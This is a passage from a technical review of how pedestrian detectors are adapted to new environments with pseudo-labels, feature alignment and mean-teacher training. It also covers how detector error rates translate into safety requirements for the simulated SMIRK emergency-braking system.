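The hard negatives were less pure. Jin and colleagues ran a Caltech-trained Faster R-CNN on 40 YouTube videos of driving and walking, about 20 hours in total, and kept 14,967 frames that contained at least one isolated and one confirmed detection. They checked 328 of the hard negatives by hand and found that 244 were background and 21 were ambiguous. The other 63, nearly one in five, were apparently real pedestrians, probably because detections of small and partly hidden people also flicker. The paper reports a purity of 74.48%, or 82.18% with the ambiguous cases, but its counts give about 81% for the second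 figure.

Retraining on these frames together with the Caltech images still helped. The table gives log-average miss rates on Caltech, where lower is better.

| Further training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.83 |
| Caltech images only, for longer | 22.40 |
| With hard positives | 19.44 |
| With hard negatives | 18.78 |
| With both | 18.72 |

Another version used the same video frames as the hard-negative version but labelled the isolated detections as people. It improved only slightly on the original detector, so most of the hard-negative version's gain came from correcting those detections rather than from the extra footage.

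This Faster R-CNN was a weak starting point. With SDS-RCNN, a much better pedestrian detector, the procedure found only 2,191 frames with hard negatives. Training on them removed false detections at strict thresholds but also made the detector miss more people. The best result, 8.71, came from training on hard positives alone; adding the hard negatives worsened it to 9.12. Mislabelled pedestrians may do more harm to a detector that already makes fewer mistakes.

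Jin and colleagues used the YouTube videos as extra training material to improve detectors on their original benchmarks, not to adapt them to a new environment. When they tested their face detectors on a dataset with a different style of image, hard negatives again reduced false positives, but overall performance did not consistently improve. They suspected that training on the videos had fitted the detector more closely to images unlike those in that dataset. A developer who wants to adapt a detector to a city would need video from that city.

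### From clear days to night and rain

Several of the same researchers then applied the idea to adaptation. In *Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training* (2019), RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on 12,477 labelled BDD100K images taken by day in clear weather. For the target domain, they used 18,000 unlabelled videos (about 21.6 million frames) recorded at night, at dusk, or in rain, snow, fog or cloud.

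The detector runs on every frame, and each box that scores above 0.8 becomes a pseudo-label. A tracking program then links these boxes into tracks and follows each object through frames where the detector's score fell below 0.8. The boxes it adds in those frames are the hard positives. Finally, the method deletes every track shorter than 10 frames (a third of a second), since tracks this short are assumed to be spurious. The researchers trained on about 100,000 of the resulting frames, alternating them with the labelled daytime images.

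A wrong pseudo-label does less harm if the network isn't pushed all the way towards it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues therefore replaced the usual label of 1 with a soft label:

$$\tilde y=\lambda s+(1-\lambda)$$

The value s is the original confidence score for a box from the detector, or the threshold, 0.8, for a box that only the tracker found. λ sets how far the label moves from 1 towards s. With λ = 0.5, a detection that scored 0.9 gets the label 0.95, and a tracker-only box gets 0.9.

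Choosing λ well would take labelled target images, so they also tried two versions without it. In the first, constrained soft labels, detector boxes keep their original score as the label and tracker-only boxes get a full 1. If p is the network's current confidence, the slope of the training loss with respect to the raw score behind it is:

$$p-\tilde y$$

If the detector already gave a pedestrian a score of 0.9, the slope starts at zero, so training leaves the score unchanged. If the detector missed a pedestrian that the tracker found, and gave it a score of 0.3, the slope is −0.7, so training raises the score strongly.

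The second version, score mapping, adjusts the detector's scores for the new conditions. Let F(d) be the share of target detections that score d or less, and G the same function for source detections. The new label is:

$$G^{-1}(F(d))$$

If a night-time score of 0.85 is higher than 40% of the target scores, and the daytime score at the same rank is 0.92, the label becomes 0.92. The assumption is that a detector trained on labelled night images would produce about the same spread of scores as the original detector does by day. That spread includes the scores of false boxes, so in a city with many unfamiliar bollards, the mapping would raise the bollards' labels along with the pedestrians'.

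The same mapping can set the threshold for pseudo-labels without anyone looking at the target videos. The researchers picked a source threshold for a chosen precision, such as 95%, and mapped it to the target. This gave 0.81, almost the same as the 0.8 they had chosen by watching five videos. The choice of threshold had little effect on AP, which was between 27.1 and 27.7 for any threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, and 25.9 for 0.9.

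The table shows AP on 8,236 labelled target images, averaged over five training runs for each adapted detector. Higher is better.

| Training | AP |
|---|---|
| Clear daytime images only | 15.21 |
| Plus detector boxes | 26.16 |
| Plus tracker-only boxes | 26.28 |
| Plus both | 27.11 |
| Plus both, with score mapping | 28.02 |
| Plus both, with constrained soft labels | 28.43 |
| Plus both, with soft labels at λ = 0.3 | 28.59 |
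| Image-level feature alignment | 23.65 |

Feature alignment, the main alternative at the time, trains the network to produce features that can't be used to tell which domain an image came from. It did better than self-training in a parallel experiment on faces in surveillance video, where its best version scored 22.18 against 20.65 for constrained soft labels. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on BDD100K because the target images vary so much in weather and light.

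When the target test images were split by weather and time of day, night was clearly the hardest condition for the unadapted detector and for the two adapted ones, which used feature alignment and constrained soft labels. Overall, both adapted detectors improved substantially on the original, and constrained soft labels consistently beat feature alignment across the conditions.

### How much of the gain came from video

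Detector boxes alone account for 10.95 of the 13.22 points gained with constrained soft labels, and these boxes could have come from unconnected photographs instead of video. Tracking added about one point, and soft labels a little over one more.

In the paper's supplement, RoyChowdhury and colleagues also tested the detectors on clear daytime images, the conditions of the original training set. AP rose from 20.07 to 31.36, almost as large a gain as on the target images. Much of the improvement at night and in rain may therefore have come from the extra training images, which outnumbered the labelled ones eight to one, and only part of it from adaptation to the new conditions. A detector trained with human labels on 57,513 images reached 35.38 on the same daytime test, so the pseudo-labels produced roughly three quarters of the gain that human labels did.

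AP also can't show whether false alarms became rarer. In the supplement's example images, the adapted detectors find prominent people whom the original missed, but they also add a few false positives. Every adapted detector mistakes part of a wheel for a pedestrian, which could cause false braking. In another example, a detector trained with ordinary labels classifies a motorcycle rider as a pedestrian. Training with soft labels avoids this error, but the error couldn't cause false braking.

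The number of pseudo-labels is a possible sign of errors. RoyChowdhury (2020), in *Improving Visual Recognition with Unlabeled Data*, reports an average of 1.35 human labels per image and 3.5 pseudo-labels per image. The selected video frames may have been more crowded, since a frame without detections offers nothing to train on. If they weren't, many of the pseudo-labels were false or duplicated. A manual check like the one by Jin and colleagues would show whether they were.

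Purer labels wouldn't necessarily produce a better detector, though. *De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) adapted a detector from photographs to comics. Updating the pseudo-labels during training lowered the score slightly, from 46.5% to 46.1%. Its proposed remedy is to reduce the share of easy examples among the pseudo-labels. This supports the case for hard positives, because a detector has least to learn from the boxes it already scores highly.

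### Errors that persist from frame to frame

If the detector detects a poster or post as a pedestrian in every frame, the error passes any test of consistency. The 10-frame minimum hardly helps, because a car at 50 km/h covers less than five metres in a third of a second, and a roadside bollard can stay in view for much longer.

Tracking can make such an error worse. Suppose a bollard is in view for 30 frames and scores 0.9 in 24 of them and 0.7 in the other six. The tracker links the 24 detections and fills in the other six frames. With constrained soft labels, the 24 boxes keep the label 0.9, so training does nothing to lower their scores, and the other six get the label 1. Training then pushes the detector most strongly to classify the bollard as a person in the six frames where it had come closest to rejecting it. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, a one-frame gap in the same track would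 also become a hard positive.

Box re-ranking could handle this bollard better, because a cluster of such boxes, with a mean score of 0.86, would start as background no matter how consistently the detector reported them. Video is more useful for the opposite error, a single high score on an object that usually scores low.

The minimum track length also removes some real pedestrians. Someone visible between two parked cars for a quarter of a second produces a track of seven or eight frames, which the method deletes. Training then treats unlabelled regions as background, so the detector may learn to ignore people in this situation. The AP figures would not reveal this, because such people are a small share of any test set.

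Better tracking solves only some of the problems with learning from unlabelled driving video. In *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling*, Aydemir, Güney and Xie (2026) run several trackers on unlabelled video and train a separate model, the verifier, to choose the most reliable one in each frame. Their trackers follow individual points rather than people, but the same idea could reduce cases where a track slips from a pedestrian onto a nearby wall. It wouldn't help when a detector mistakes a bollard for a pedestrian, because every tracker would follow the bollard correctly.

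### Evidence from other drives, sensors and maps

Distinguishing a steady false detection from a person requires information that the detector didn't use to produce its score. A second drive past the same place could provide it. A bollard will still be there a week later, while the pedestrians will have moved on, so a box that recurs at the same map position on every drive is probably background. This method requires an accurate position for each box, and it would fail at a bus stop where somebody is always waiting.

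Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could help distinguish a poster of a person from a pedestrian because the poster is flat. A post is harder to distinguish because it is solid and upright like a person, and a distant pedestrian may return only a few points.

Simple geometry can also rule out some boxes from a single camera. On a flat road, let h be the height of the camera, a the height of a box in pixels, and b the distance in pixels from the horizon down to the bottom of the box. If the object stands on the road, its real height is:

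$$H=h\,\frac{a}{b}$$

If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, a box 50 pixels tall whose bottom edge is 70 pixels below the horizon belongs to an object one metre high. The object could be a bollard or a small child, so deleting every box with this estimated height from the pseudo-labels would be dangerous. The estimate also goes wrong on hills, where a map of the road's slope would help, and for posters, which don't stand on the ground.

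Labels can also come from equipment fixed beside the road. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) uses roadside units to produce pseudo-labels for a car's own 3D detector. A fixed sensor records the same posts all day while people walk past, so the background is easier to separate. In the test, a detector called CenterPoint was moved from a rural town to an urban one (both apparently simulated), where it initially reached an AP of only 59.2% for cars. Further training on the roadside labels improved it consistently, and it reached 76.1% for cyclists, compared with 68.5% for a detector trained from scratch. Combining roadside labels with labels from the car's own sensors worked better than using roadside labels alone, which suggests that the two sets contain different errors. The approach depends on a city having such equipment, and a developer would still have to check that the result holds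 on real streets.

Any filter for pseudo-labels also needs a test on labels that the filter didn't produce. The filter in *Data-Efficient Crosswalk Segmentation from Overhead CCTV via Confidence- and Geometry-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) keeps 1,000 of 5,926 unlabelled frames, choosing those in which the model is confident and the largest crosswalk region covers a plausible 5–40% of the image. The model trained on them scored 98.52%, compared with the 88.91% that an earlier model had reached on 40 hand-labelled images. But the paper reports that the program had left out all the hand-labelled images by mistake, so the higher score measures only agreement with other pseudo-labels. If the filter had consistently accepted some other road marking as a crosswalk, a model that repeated the error would have scored just as well.

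## Aligning features and training with a teacher model

Most methods for adapting a detector need neither video nor clusters of boxes. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (Oza, Sindagi and colleagues, 2021) sorted the early ones into six families. Two approaches have since dominated the research. Feature alignment trains the network to produce similar features for images from the old and the new place. Mean-teacher training uses a slowly changing copy of the detector to label images from the new place, and the detector learns from those labels. Both normally combine labelled images from the old place with unlabelled images from the new one, and neither has a dedicated step for removing false positives.

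### A bound on the error in a new place

Feature alignment draws on a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved for classifiers. Suppose a classifier h labels crops of an image as "person" or "background", with an error rate of ε_S(h) on source crops and ε_T(h) on target crops. Then:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T)+\lambda^*$$

The divergence d(S,T) compares the share of source crops on which two classifiers disagree with the share of target crops on which they disagree. It is twice the largest gap between these shares across all pairs of classifiers that the network could represent. The last term, λ*, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier can reach.

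To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If h is wrong about a target crop, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement on target crops. That rate exceeds the rate on source crops by at most half the divergence. On source crops, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

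If the source error is 4%, half the divergence is 10% and the joint error is 3%, the target error is at most their sum, 17%. Developers can measure the source error and estimate the divergence from unlabelled images, but they can't measure the joint error because it depends on the target labels. Alignment methods reduce the divergence and rely on the joint error staying small.

The theorem is only a rough guide for detectors, as Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) explain in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a review of cross-domain detection. Average precision depends on how all the boxes are ranked, so it isn't an average of separate errors. The theorem also assumes that the inputs stay fixed, but a detector proposes its own candidate boxes, so changing the network changes which crops its final stage has to classify.

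### Domain classifiers and a reversed gradient

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, brought feature alignment to Faster R-CNN. (They worked at ETH Zurich and are a different group from the one behind box re-ranking.) They estimate the divergence with a domain classifier, a small network that receives features and predicts whether they came from a source or a target image. In the simpler version of the divergence that they use, the minimum is over all possible domain classifiers:

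$$d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)=2\left(1-\min_{h}\big[\text{err}_S(h)+\text{err}_T(h)\big]\right)$$

If the best domain classifier makes no errors, the divergence is 2. If it can only guess, its two error rates add up to 1 and the divergence is 0.

The method attaches two domain classifiers to the detector. One uses every cell of the feature map to address differences in light, style and scale that affect the whole image. The other uses the features of each candidate box to address differences in how objects look. A further loss term penalises inconsistent predictions between the two.

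Ordinary training would adjust the feature layers to make the domain classifiers more accurate. A gradient reversal layer does the opposite. If w stands for the weights of a domain classifier, θ for those of the feature layers and η for the step size, one training step is:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial w}\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

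Each domain classifier learns to tell the domains apart, while the feature layers learn to make this harder. The detection loss L_det uses only source images, because only they have labels. The weight λ, set to 0.1, limits how much alignment changes the features. After training, the developer removes the domain classifiers, so the adapted detector runs as fast as the original.

The table shows average precision when the source is Cityscapes and the target is Foggy Cityscapes. Higher is better.

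| Version | People | Riders | Cars | Average of eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.8 | 23.6 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Image-level classifier | 22.9 | 30.7 | 39.0 | 25.7 |
| Box-level classifier | 23.6 | 30.6 | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| Both | 24.2 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 26.6 |
| Both, with consistency term | 25.0 | 31.0 | 40.5 | 27.6 |

The score for people rises by 7.2 points, less than the average gain of 8.8 across all classes, so the average overstates how much this method improves pedestrian detection. Cars, trucks, buses and trains each gain 10 to 14 points, while people, riders, motorcycles and bicycles each gain 4 to 8.

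Using a better detector improved the detection of people more than the adaptation did. Yao and colleagues trained a DETR detector on clear Cityscapes images, and without adaptation it scored 38.9 for people in fog, almost 14 points above the adapted detector of 2018. The two studies also used different training settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues also counted false positives separately, though only for cars. They took the 20,000 most confident boxes from each of three detectors transferred from KITTI to Cityscapes: one unadapted, one aligned at the image level and one at the box level. Both adapted detectors produced more correct boxes and far fewer false ones, which are the same finding because the total was fixed. If the boxes came from the 500 validation images, the count covers 40 per image, about four times the number of cars, so it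 extends far down the confidence ranking. A braking system would use a much stricter confidence threshold, where the number of false boxes could have changed differently.

The two comparisons of box re-ranking on cars list identical scores for the same three rival methods, and the 2018 scores also help explain why. One of the listed scores is 38.5, which Chen and colleagues report for KITTI to Cityscapes. For Sim10k to Cityscapes, they report 38.97. If theirs is the rival method listed at 38.5, someone copied the KITTI score into the Sim10k table, although the correct score would still be well below the 44.0 of box re-ranking.

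### Why matching features can't teach a detector to reject a bollard

Suppose the detector gives an unfamiliar bollard in a new city a pedestrian score of 0.9. The detection loss can't lower this score, because no source image contains the bollard. The domain loss has no information about which objects are people, because its only labels are "source" and "target".

The domain loss can still change the score by accident. If the bollard's features are unusual, the domain classifier can use them to recognise target images, so the reversed gradient pushes them towards features that also occur in source images. If the bollard already scores 0.9, the detector classifies its features as a person before this push begins. The features may end up near those of a tree trunk, which would remove the false alarm, or even nearer to those of a person, which would make it worse.

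A change in the number of pedestrians can make false positives unavoidable. The table gives hypothetical shares of the crops that a detector must classify.

| Kind of crop | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 5% |
| Familiar background | 90% | 85% |
| Bollards | 0% | 10% |

Suppose 10% of source crops and 5% of target crops show people. Suppose also that alignment gives source and target features the same distribution, and that the detector classifies every source crop correctly. The detector then labels 10% of source crops as people, so it must also label 10% of target crops as people, and at least half of those target detections are false. The divergence and the source error are both zero, but the joint error is now at least 5%.

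Alignment can fail even if people make up the same share of both domains, say 10%. The features could match perfectly with every target bollard among the source people and every target person among the source background, and a domain classifier couldn't distinguish this from the correct arrangement. In practice, alignment is only partial and the source labels keep some order in the features, so alignment pushes the features toward these errors but doesn't always produce them.

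Most of that pressure also comes from the background. In the 1000 by 600 pixel example image, a person 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall covers about 16 of the feature map's 2,400 cells, less than 1%. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that image-level alignment therefore mostly matches roads and buildings, and may blur the features that distinguish people from the background. Box-level alignment focuses on objects but depends on good candidate boxes in the new environment.

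Tests on Foggy Cityscapes can't reveal any of these problems, because it has the same kinds of objects and the same share of people as Cityscapes. This makes it close to the best case for alignment. On the varied BDD100K videos, as described above, alignment helped less than self-training.

### How a mean teacher works

Mean-teacher training starts with two identical copies of a detector. At each step, the teacher processes a target image that is nearly unchanged, perhaps flipped or resized, and its confident boxes become pseudo-labels. The student processes a harder version of the same image, with altered colours and blanked-out patches, and trains to produce the same boxes. It also trains on labelled source images. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

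$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

The constant α is just below 1. If it is 0.999, the student's weights from 693 steps ago count half as much in the average as its current ones. This averaging smooths out the student's fluctuations, which makes the labels steadier. After training, the developer keeps the teacher and discards the student.

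It is essential that the teacher and student receive different versions of the image. If the teacher detects a person in a clear view, the student has to detect the same person with half the body blanked out. In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) compared ways of altering the student's images on Foggy Cityscapes. Average precision over all classes was 52.6 when they only flipped and resized the images, 59.0 when they also changed the colours, and 63.1 when they also blanked out patches.

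The same procedure can reinforce a false alarm. If the teacher labels a bollard as a person, the student learns to detect it as a person even when its colours are altered or its top is missing. The student's weights then update the teacher's, which raises the teacher's score for the bollard further.

In a simple model of the threshold's effect, the teacher labels an object "person" if it scores the object above 0.8 and "background" otherwise. In each round, the student's score moves halfway towards that label, and the teacher's score then moves a tenth of the way towards the student's. The table gives the teacher's score.

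| Object | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollard A | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Bollard B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Distant pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A small difference in the starting score determines whether a false alarm grows or disappears, and the detection of the pedestrian disappears along with the false alarm at bollard B. The averaging slows this process but doesn't reverse it. In a real network the three scores would not be independent, because training on clearly visible people also raises the scores of distant ones. But the procedure gives the network no evidence that bollard A is not a person.

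Deshmukh and colleagues call this false-positive amplification and consider it inherent in self-training, because when the model is the only source of target labels, nothing else corrects its errors. Stricter thresholds and slow averaging reduce the risk but do not remove it.

### Attempts to weaken the loop

One remedy is to drop the threshold and use the teacher's score itself as a soft label. In the simple model, bollard A would then stay at 0.85. The constrained soft labels for driving video worked in a similar way. Soft labels stop the score from growing but don't lower it, and the student still learns to give the bollard 0.85 when part of it is missing. On Foggy Cityscapes, Kay and colleagues measured an average precision over all classes of 64.0 with soft labels and 63.7 with ordinary ones, a difference within the variation between training runs. These scores don't show whether soft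 labels reduced false positives.

*De-Simplifying Pseudo Labels to Enhancing Domain Adaptive Object Detection* examines false positives among the pseudo-labels. Late in training, many of them accumulate at confidences of 0.3 or below. The paper's method, DeSimPL, gives low-confidence pseudo-labels less weight in the part of the loss that concerns the box's location, but full weight in the part that teaches the network whether the box contains a person. This can't stop a confident false positive such as bollard A, which would keep a high weight in both parts.

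Other methods combine a teacher with alignment. Adaptive Teacher applies a domain classifier to the student's features, partly to reduce false pseudo-labels. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) state in *Self-Aware Adaptive Alignment* that Adaptive Teacher still produces false pseudo-labels, but they don't measure how many. They present their own method as a tool for intelligent transport but test it on clip art and comics. On clip art, both methods greatly raised the AP for people, from 40.4 without adaptation to 77.2 with Adaptive Teacher and 76.3 with the new method. However, results on drawings are weak evidence about false alarms on a street.

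### Weak baselines and unfair oracles

Papers on both approaches have reported large gains, and some report adapted detectors that beat the oracle. Kay and colleagues found that many of these comparisons were unfair because the adapted detectors used strong image alterations and averaged weights, while the unadapted detector and the oracle did not. Neither technique needs target images, so an improvement from them isn't evidence of adaptation.

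Adding both to the comparison models raised the unadapted detector's score on Foggy Cityscapes by 7.2 points and the oracle's by 2.6. The next table shows how much alignment and self-training improved an unadapted detector in the same study, again in average precision over eight classes.

| Training | Score on Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| Source images only | 59.1 |
| With feature alignment | 61.7 |
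| With self-training | 63.7 |
| With both | 63.9 |

Alignment adds 2.6 points by itself and only 0.2 on top of self-training. If 59.1 is the improved baseline's score, as seems likely, an old-style baseline would have scored about 51.9, and the same self-trained detector would have appeared to gain 11.8 points instead of 4.6.

Kay and colleagues also rebuilt five earlier methods with one detector and the same settings. In the test of moving from the computer-generated Sim10k dataset to Cityscapes, the unadapted detector beat all five. Only their own method, ALDI++, which used no alignment, beat the unadapted detector. None of the five surpassed a fair oracle on any of the three tests. ALDI++ came within 0.4 points of the oracle on Foggy Cityscapes and exceeded it in one variant that started from weaker pre-training.

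The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of adaptation method. An unadapted detector with a ResNet-50 backbone outperformed every adapted detector with the older VGG backbone, and an unadapted detector with a transformer backbone outperformed every adapted ResNet-50 detector.

Even these more modest gains may be overstated. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that they, like everyone before them, used labelled target images to choose settings and decide which version of the detector to keep. This is impossible without target labels, and Yu and colleagues showed how much worse the last version of a detector can be than the best.

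The April 2026 review by Deshmukh and colleagues adds that a single average can hide which part of a detector improved. They recommend reporting how many objects have a candidate box, how well the detector classifies correctly placed boxes, and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. They credit almost none of the roughly 60 methods in their tables with addressing the last of these, although every pseudo-label threshold depends on it. The review reports no new experiments, and some of its verdicts are broad. For example, it lists "bias amplification" as the main failure of nearly every method, including Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN, which uses no pseudo-labels.

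Studies in this area rarely count false positives separately. Chen and colleagues do so for cars, and the DeSimPL paper tracks false pseudo-labels during training, which are different from the trained detector's false detections. Kay and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues mainly report average precision. To find out whether either approach reduces needless braking for pedestrians, a developer would have to run the adapted detector at a fixed threshold and count its false detections.

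### Labels from another model or another camera

A teacher that isn't a copy of the student can break the loop. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) introduces DINO Teacher, whose labeller uses DINOv2, a large network trained on images without human labels. The researchers freeze DINOv2's weights and train only a detection head on top, using source images. They report that this labeller works better than a standard mean teacher, particularly on BDD100K.

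The labeller learns only from source images, so the student's mistakes can't affect it. If it scores a bollard at 0.85, that score would stay at 0.85. The labeller can still mistake a bollard for a person, because its detection head was trained on no more bollards than any other detector trained on the source images. The hope is that DINOv2's features, learned from a much broader collection of images, separate bollards from people better.

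DINO Teacher also aligns features differently, pulling the student's features towards those of the frozen network separately for source and target images. The source and target features don't have to match each other, so a bollard can keep features unlike anything in the source domain. This avoids the problem that arises when the two domains contain unequal numbers of pedestrians.

Vision-language models can name the object in a box, which a detector trained only to find people cannot do. A developer could use an open-vocabulary model to score each box against "person", "bollard" and "statue", and discard pseudo-labels for boxes that match another word better than "person". Deshmukh and colleagues describe such filtering as a way to interrupt the loop, but warn that these models may also be wrong when the new images differ greatly from their training data. How well this scoring separates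 people from unfamiliar street furniture has not yet been measured.

A thermal camera also provides independent evidence, since a bollard or a poster seldom has the heat pattern of a person. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, Guan, Luo and colleagues (2019) adapted a detector from KAIST to CVC-14, another dataset of city traffic. The detector uses paired visible and thermal images, and a separate branch of the network labels each image. Regions that both branches mark become positive labels for training those branches, while regions that either one marks become positives for the combined detector. Average precision, calculated over pixels instead of boxes, rose from 0.489 to 0.802, compared with 0.869 for training on human labels. It rose from 0.558 to 0.850 at night and from 0.399 to 0.769 by day. The paper doesn't report false positives separately,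 but it notes weaker results against cluttered backgrounds. The labelling rule may contribute to this, because a false detection in just one image becomes a positive label for the combined detector. Requiring both branches to agree there too would remove more false labels, but also more correct labels for people who are visible to only one camera.

### Adapting without source images, and on the road

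Source images remain important in mean-teacher training after the first round. When Kay and colleagues left them out of self-training, the score on Foggy Cityscapes fell from 64.5 to 59.3, almost the same as the detector's score with no adaptation. Correct labels on the source images, including correct background, apparently keep the student from drifting towards the teacher's errors. A source-free method adapts without these images, so it needs another way to limit that drift.

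DRU and the method of Yao and colleagues, the two adapted detectors in the earlier comparison on ACDC, are both source-free. Neither matched the unadapted Grounding DINO at night. Where a car's computer can run such a model, using it directly may be better than adapting a smaller detector. Otherwise, it can still label images for the smaller detector, as it did for Yao and colleagues.

Test-time adaptation updates the detector while it is in use. The detector could adjust as the car drives into fog or an unfamiliar district, without anyone collecting images there first. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this approach as well established for classifiers but barely explored for detectors. VLOD-TTA, the work in which Belal and colleagues measured the effect of rider labels, applies it to open-vocabulary detectors.

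The update needs a training goal that requires no labels. One candidate that the review mentions is to reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a box with confidence p it is:

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy of a detection score is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so reducing it raises scores above 0.5 and lowers scores below 0.5. If a bollard scores 0.85 as a pedestrian, its score moves towards 1, while a partly hidden pedestrian's score of 0.3 moves towards 0. Training only to reduce entropy therefore makes the detector more confident in both errors. Another possible training goal is consistent predictions across altered versions of the same image, but confident false detections are usually consistent too.

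A moving car that processes 20 images a second has 50 milliseconds per image for detection and any update to the detector, and a training step takes more computation than detection alone. Consecutive frames also show nearly the same scene. An hour on an empty motorway provides thousands of images with hardly any people, and a detector that keeps adapting to them may get worse at finding pedestrians in the next town. The review reports that a model can collapse when it adapts to too few images, and can forget what it learned earlier when it adapts to one domain after another.

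Updating the weights on the road would also invalidate some of the testing done before release. Feifel and colleagues found that even training runs of the same design can need very different thresholds, so a threshold chosen for the original detector may be wrong after an hour of updates, and the car has no labelled images to correct it with. It would be more cautious to collect images on the road, adapt the detector elsewhere, and test each new version on labelled images before sending it to the cars.

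## Pedestrian emergency braking: from detector errors to safety requirements

To test a detector before release, a developer must decide how many missed people and false boxes to accept. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) show how one team set these limits. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that researchers and engineers in Sweden built for a driving simulator. They published its code, images and safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They warn against installing SMIRK in a real car.

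### Two hazards and the limits on each

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. If it misses a pedestrian, that person may die, but the driver is still watching the road and can brake. The team rated unnecessary braking as slightly less severe, though it can also be fatal, and noted that the driver cannot counteract it.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds at current speeds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it reports one, an out-of-distribution check rejects the input if it differs too much from the training images. A few rules then exclude impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

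The detector must be right in at least 93% of cases within 80 metres. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most 0.001 false positives per image (FPPI) within 80 metres. A car can recover from one missed image more easily than from several close together, so in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector may miss the pedestrian no more than once.

The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases, and the team then checked in the simulator that it was workable. Earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The team did not derive any of these numbers from accident statistics. The limit on misses is much looser than the limit on false positives, which is reasonable only for driver assistance.

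### From images to hours

At 10 images a second, a camera records 36,000 images an hour. A detector with 0.1 FPPI would produce 3,600 false boxes in that time, while SMIRK's limit would allow 36. Even 36 would be far too many if the car braked for each one, but SMIRK runs its detector only when the radar has found something in the car's path, which rules out most of the images.

A developer could also require the detector to report a pedestrian in several consecutive images before the car brakes. Suppose that each image has a 10% chance of containing a false box, independently of the others. The chance of a false box in k images in a row is then:

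$$0.1^k$$

The table compares these random errors with two real objects. For each object, it gives the chance that a detector reports the object in every image of a given sequence.

| Images in a row | Random false alarms per hour | Bollard, detected in 99% of images | Partly hidden person, detected in 60% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 99% | 60% |
| 3 | 36 | 97% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 95% | 8% |

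Requiring five images before braking nearly eliminates the random errors but has almost no effect on false alarms from the bollard. The rule is much more likely to delay braking for the partly hidden person. SMIRK instead brakes on the first image that passes its checks.

### What each second of waiting costs

Waiting for more images also uses up braking distance. Feifel and colleagues estimate the distance that a car needs for automatic emergency braking as:

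$$d=d_s+d_v+\left\lceil\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}\right\rceil+\lceil v\,t\rceil$$

Here v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the processing time. The half-brackets mean rounding up to the next whole metre. The formula adds a 2-metre margin, d_s, and the 4-metre distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, d_v.

At 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second), with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a processing time of 0.4 seconds, the car travels 4 metres during processing and 12 while braking. Adding the two fixed distances gives the 22 metres used to define nearby pedestrians. Each second spent confirming a detection adds 8.3 metres, so a car that waited one second would need about 30 metres to stop. It would hit a pedestrian who stepped out 25 metres ahead, but could have avoided them by braking at once.

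At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 79 metres. A stationary pedestrian four seconds away at that speed is 78 metres away, so there is no time to wait for confirmation. But this assumes a slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. At 0.7, a typical value for dry asphalt, the car needs only 42 metres to stop, which leaves almost two seconds for confirmation. The time available therefore depends on the speed and the road surface, but some developers have used a fixed delay, including the one whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

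### A small simulated world

A safety case applies only within stated operating conditions, called the operational design domain. Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's domain simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

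All the images come from the simulator. Eight human figures each went through 616 scenarios, crossing the road at different speeds, angles and distances or walking along it. Five plain shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder), each used in 20 scenarios, represented objects that should not trigger the brakes. The simulator records exactly which pixels belong to a person, so nobody had to draw bounding boxes by hand.

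The team put different figures and shapes into three separate sets of images:

| Set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes | cylinder |
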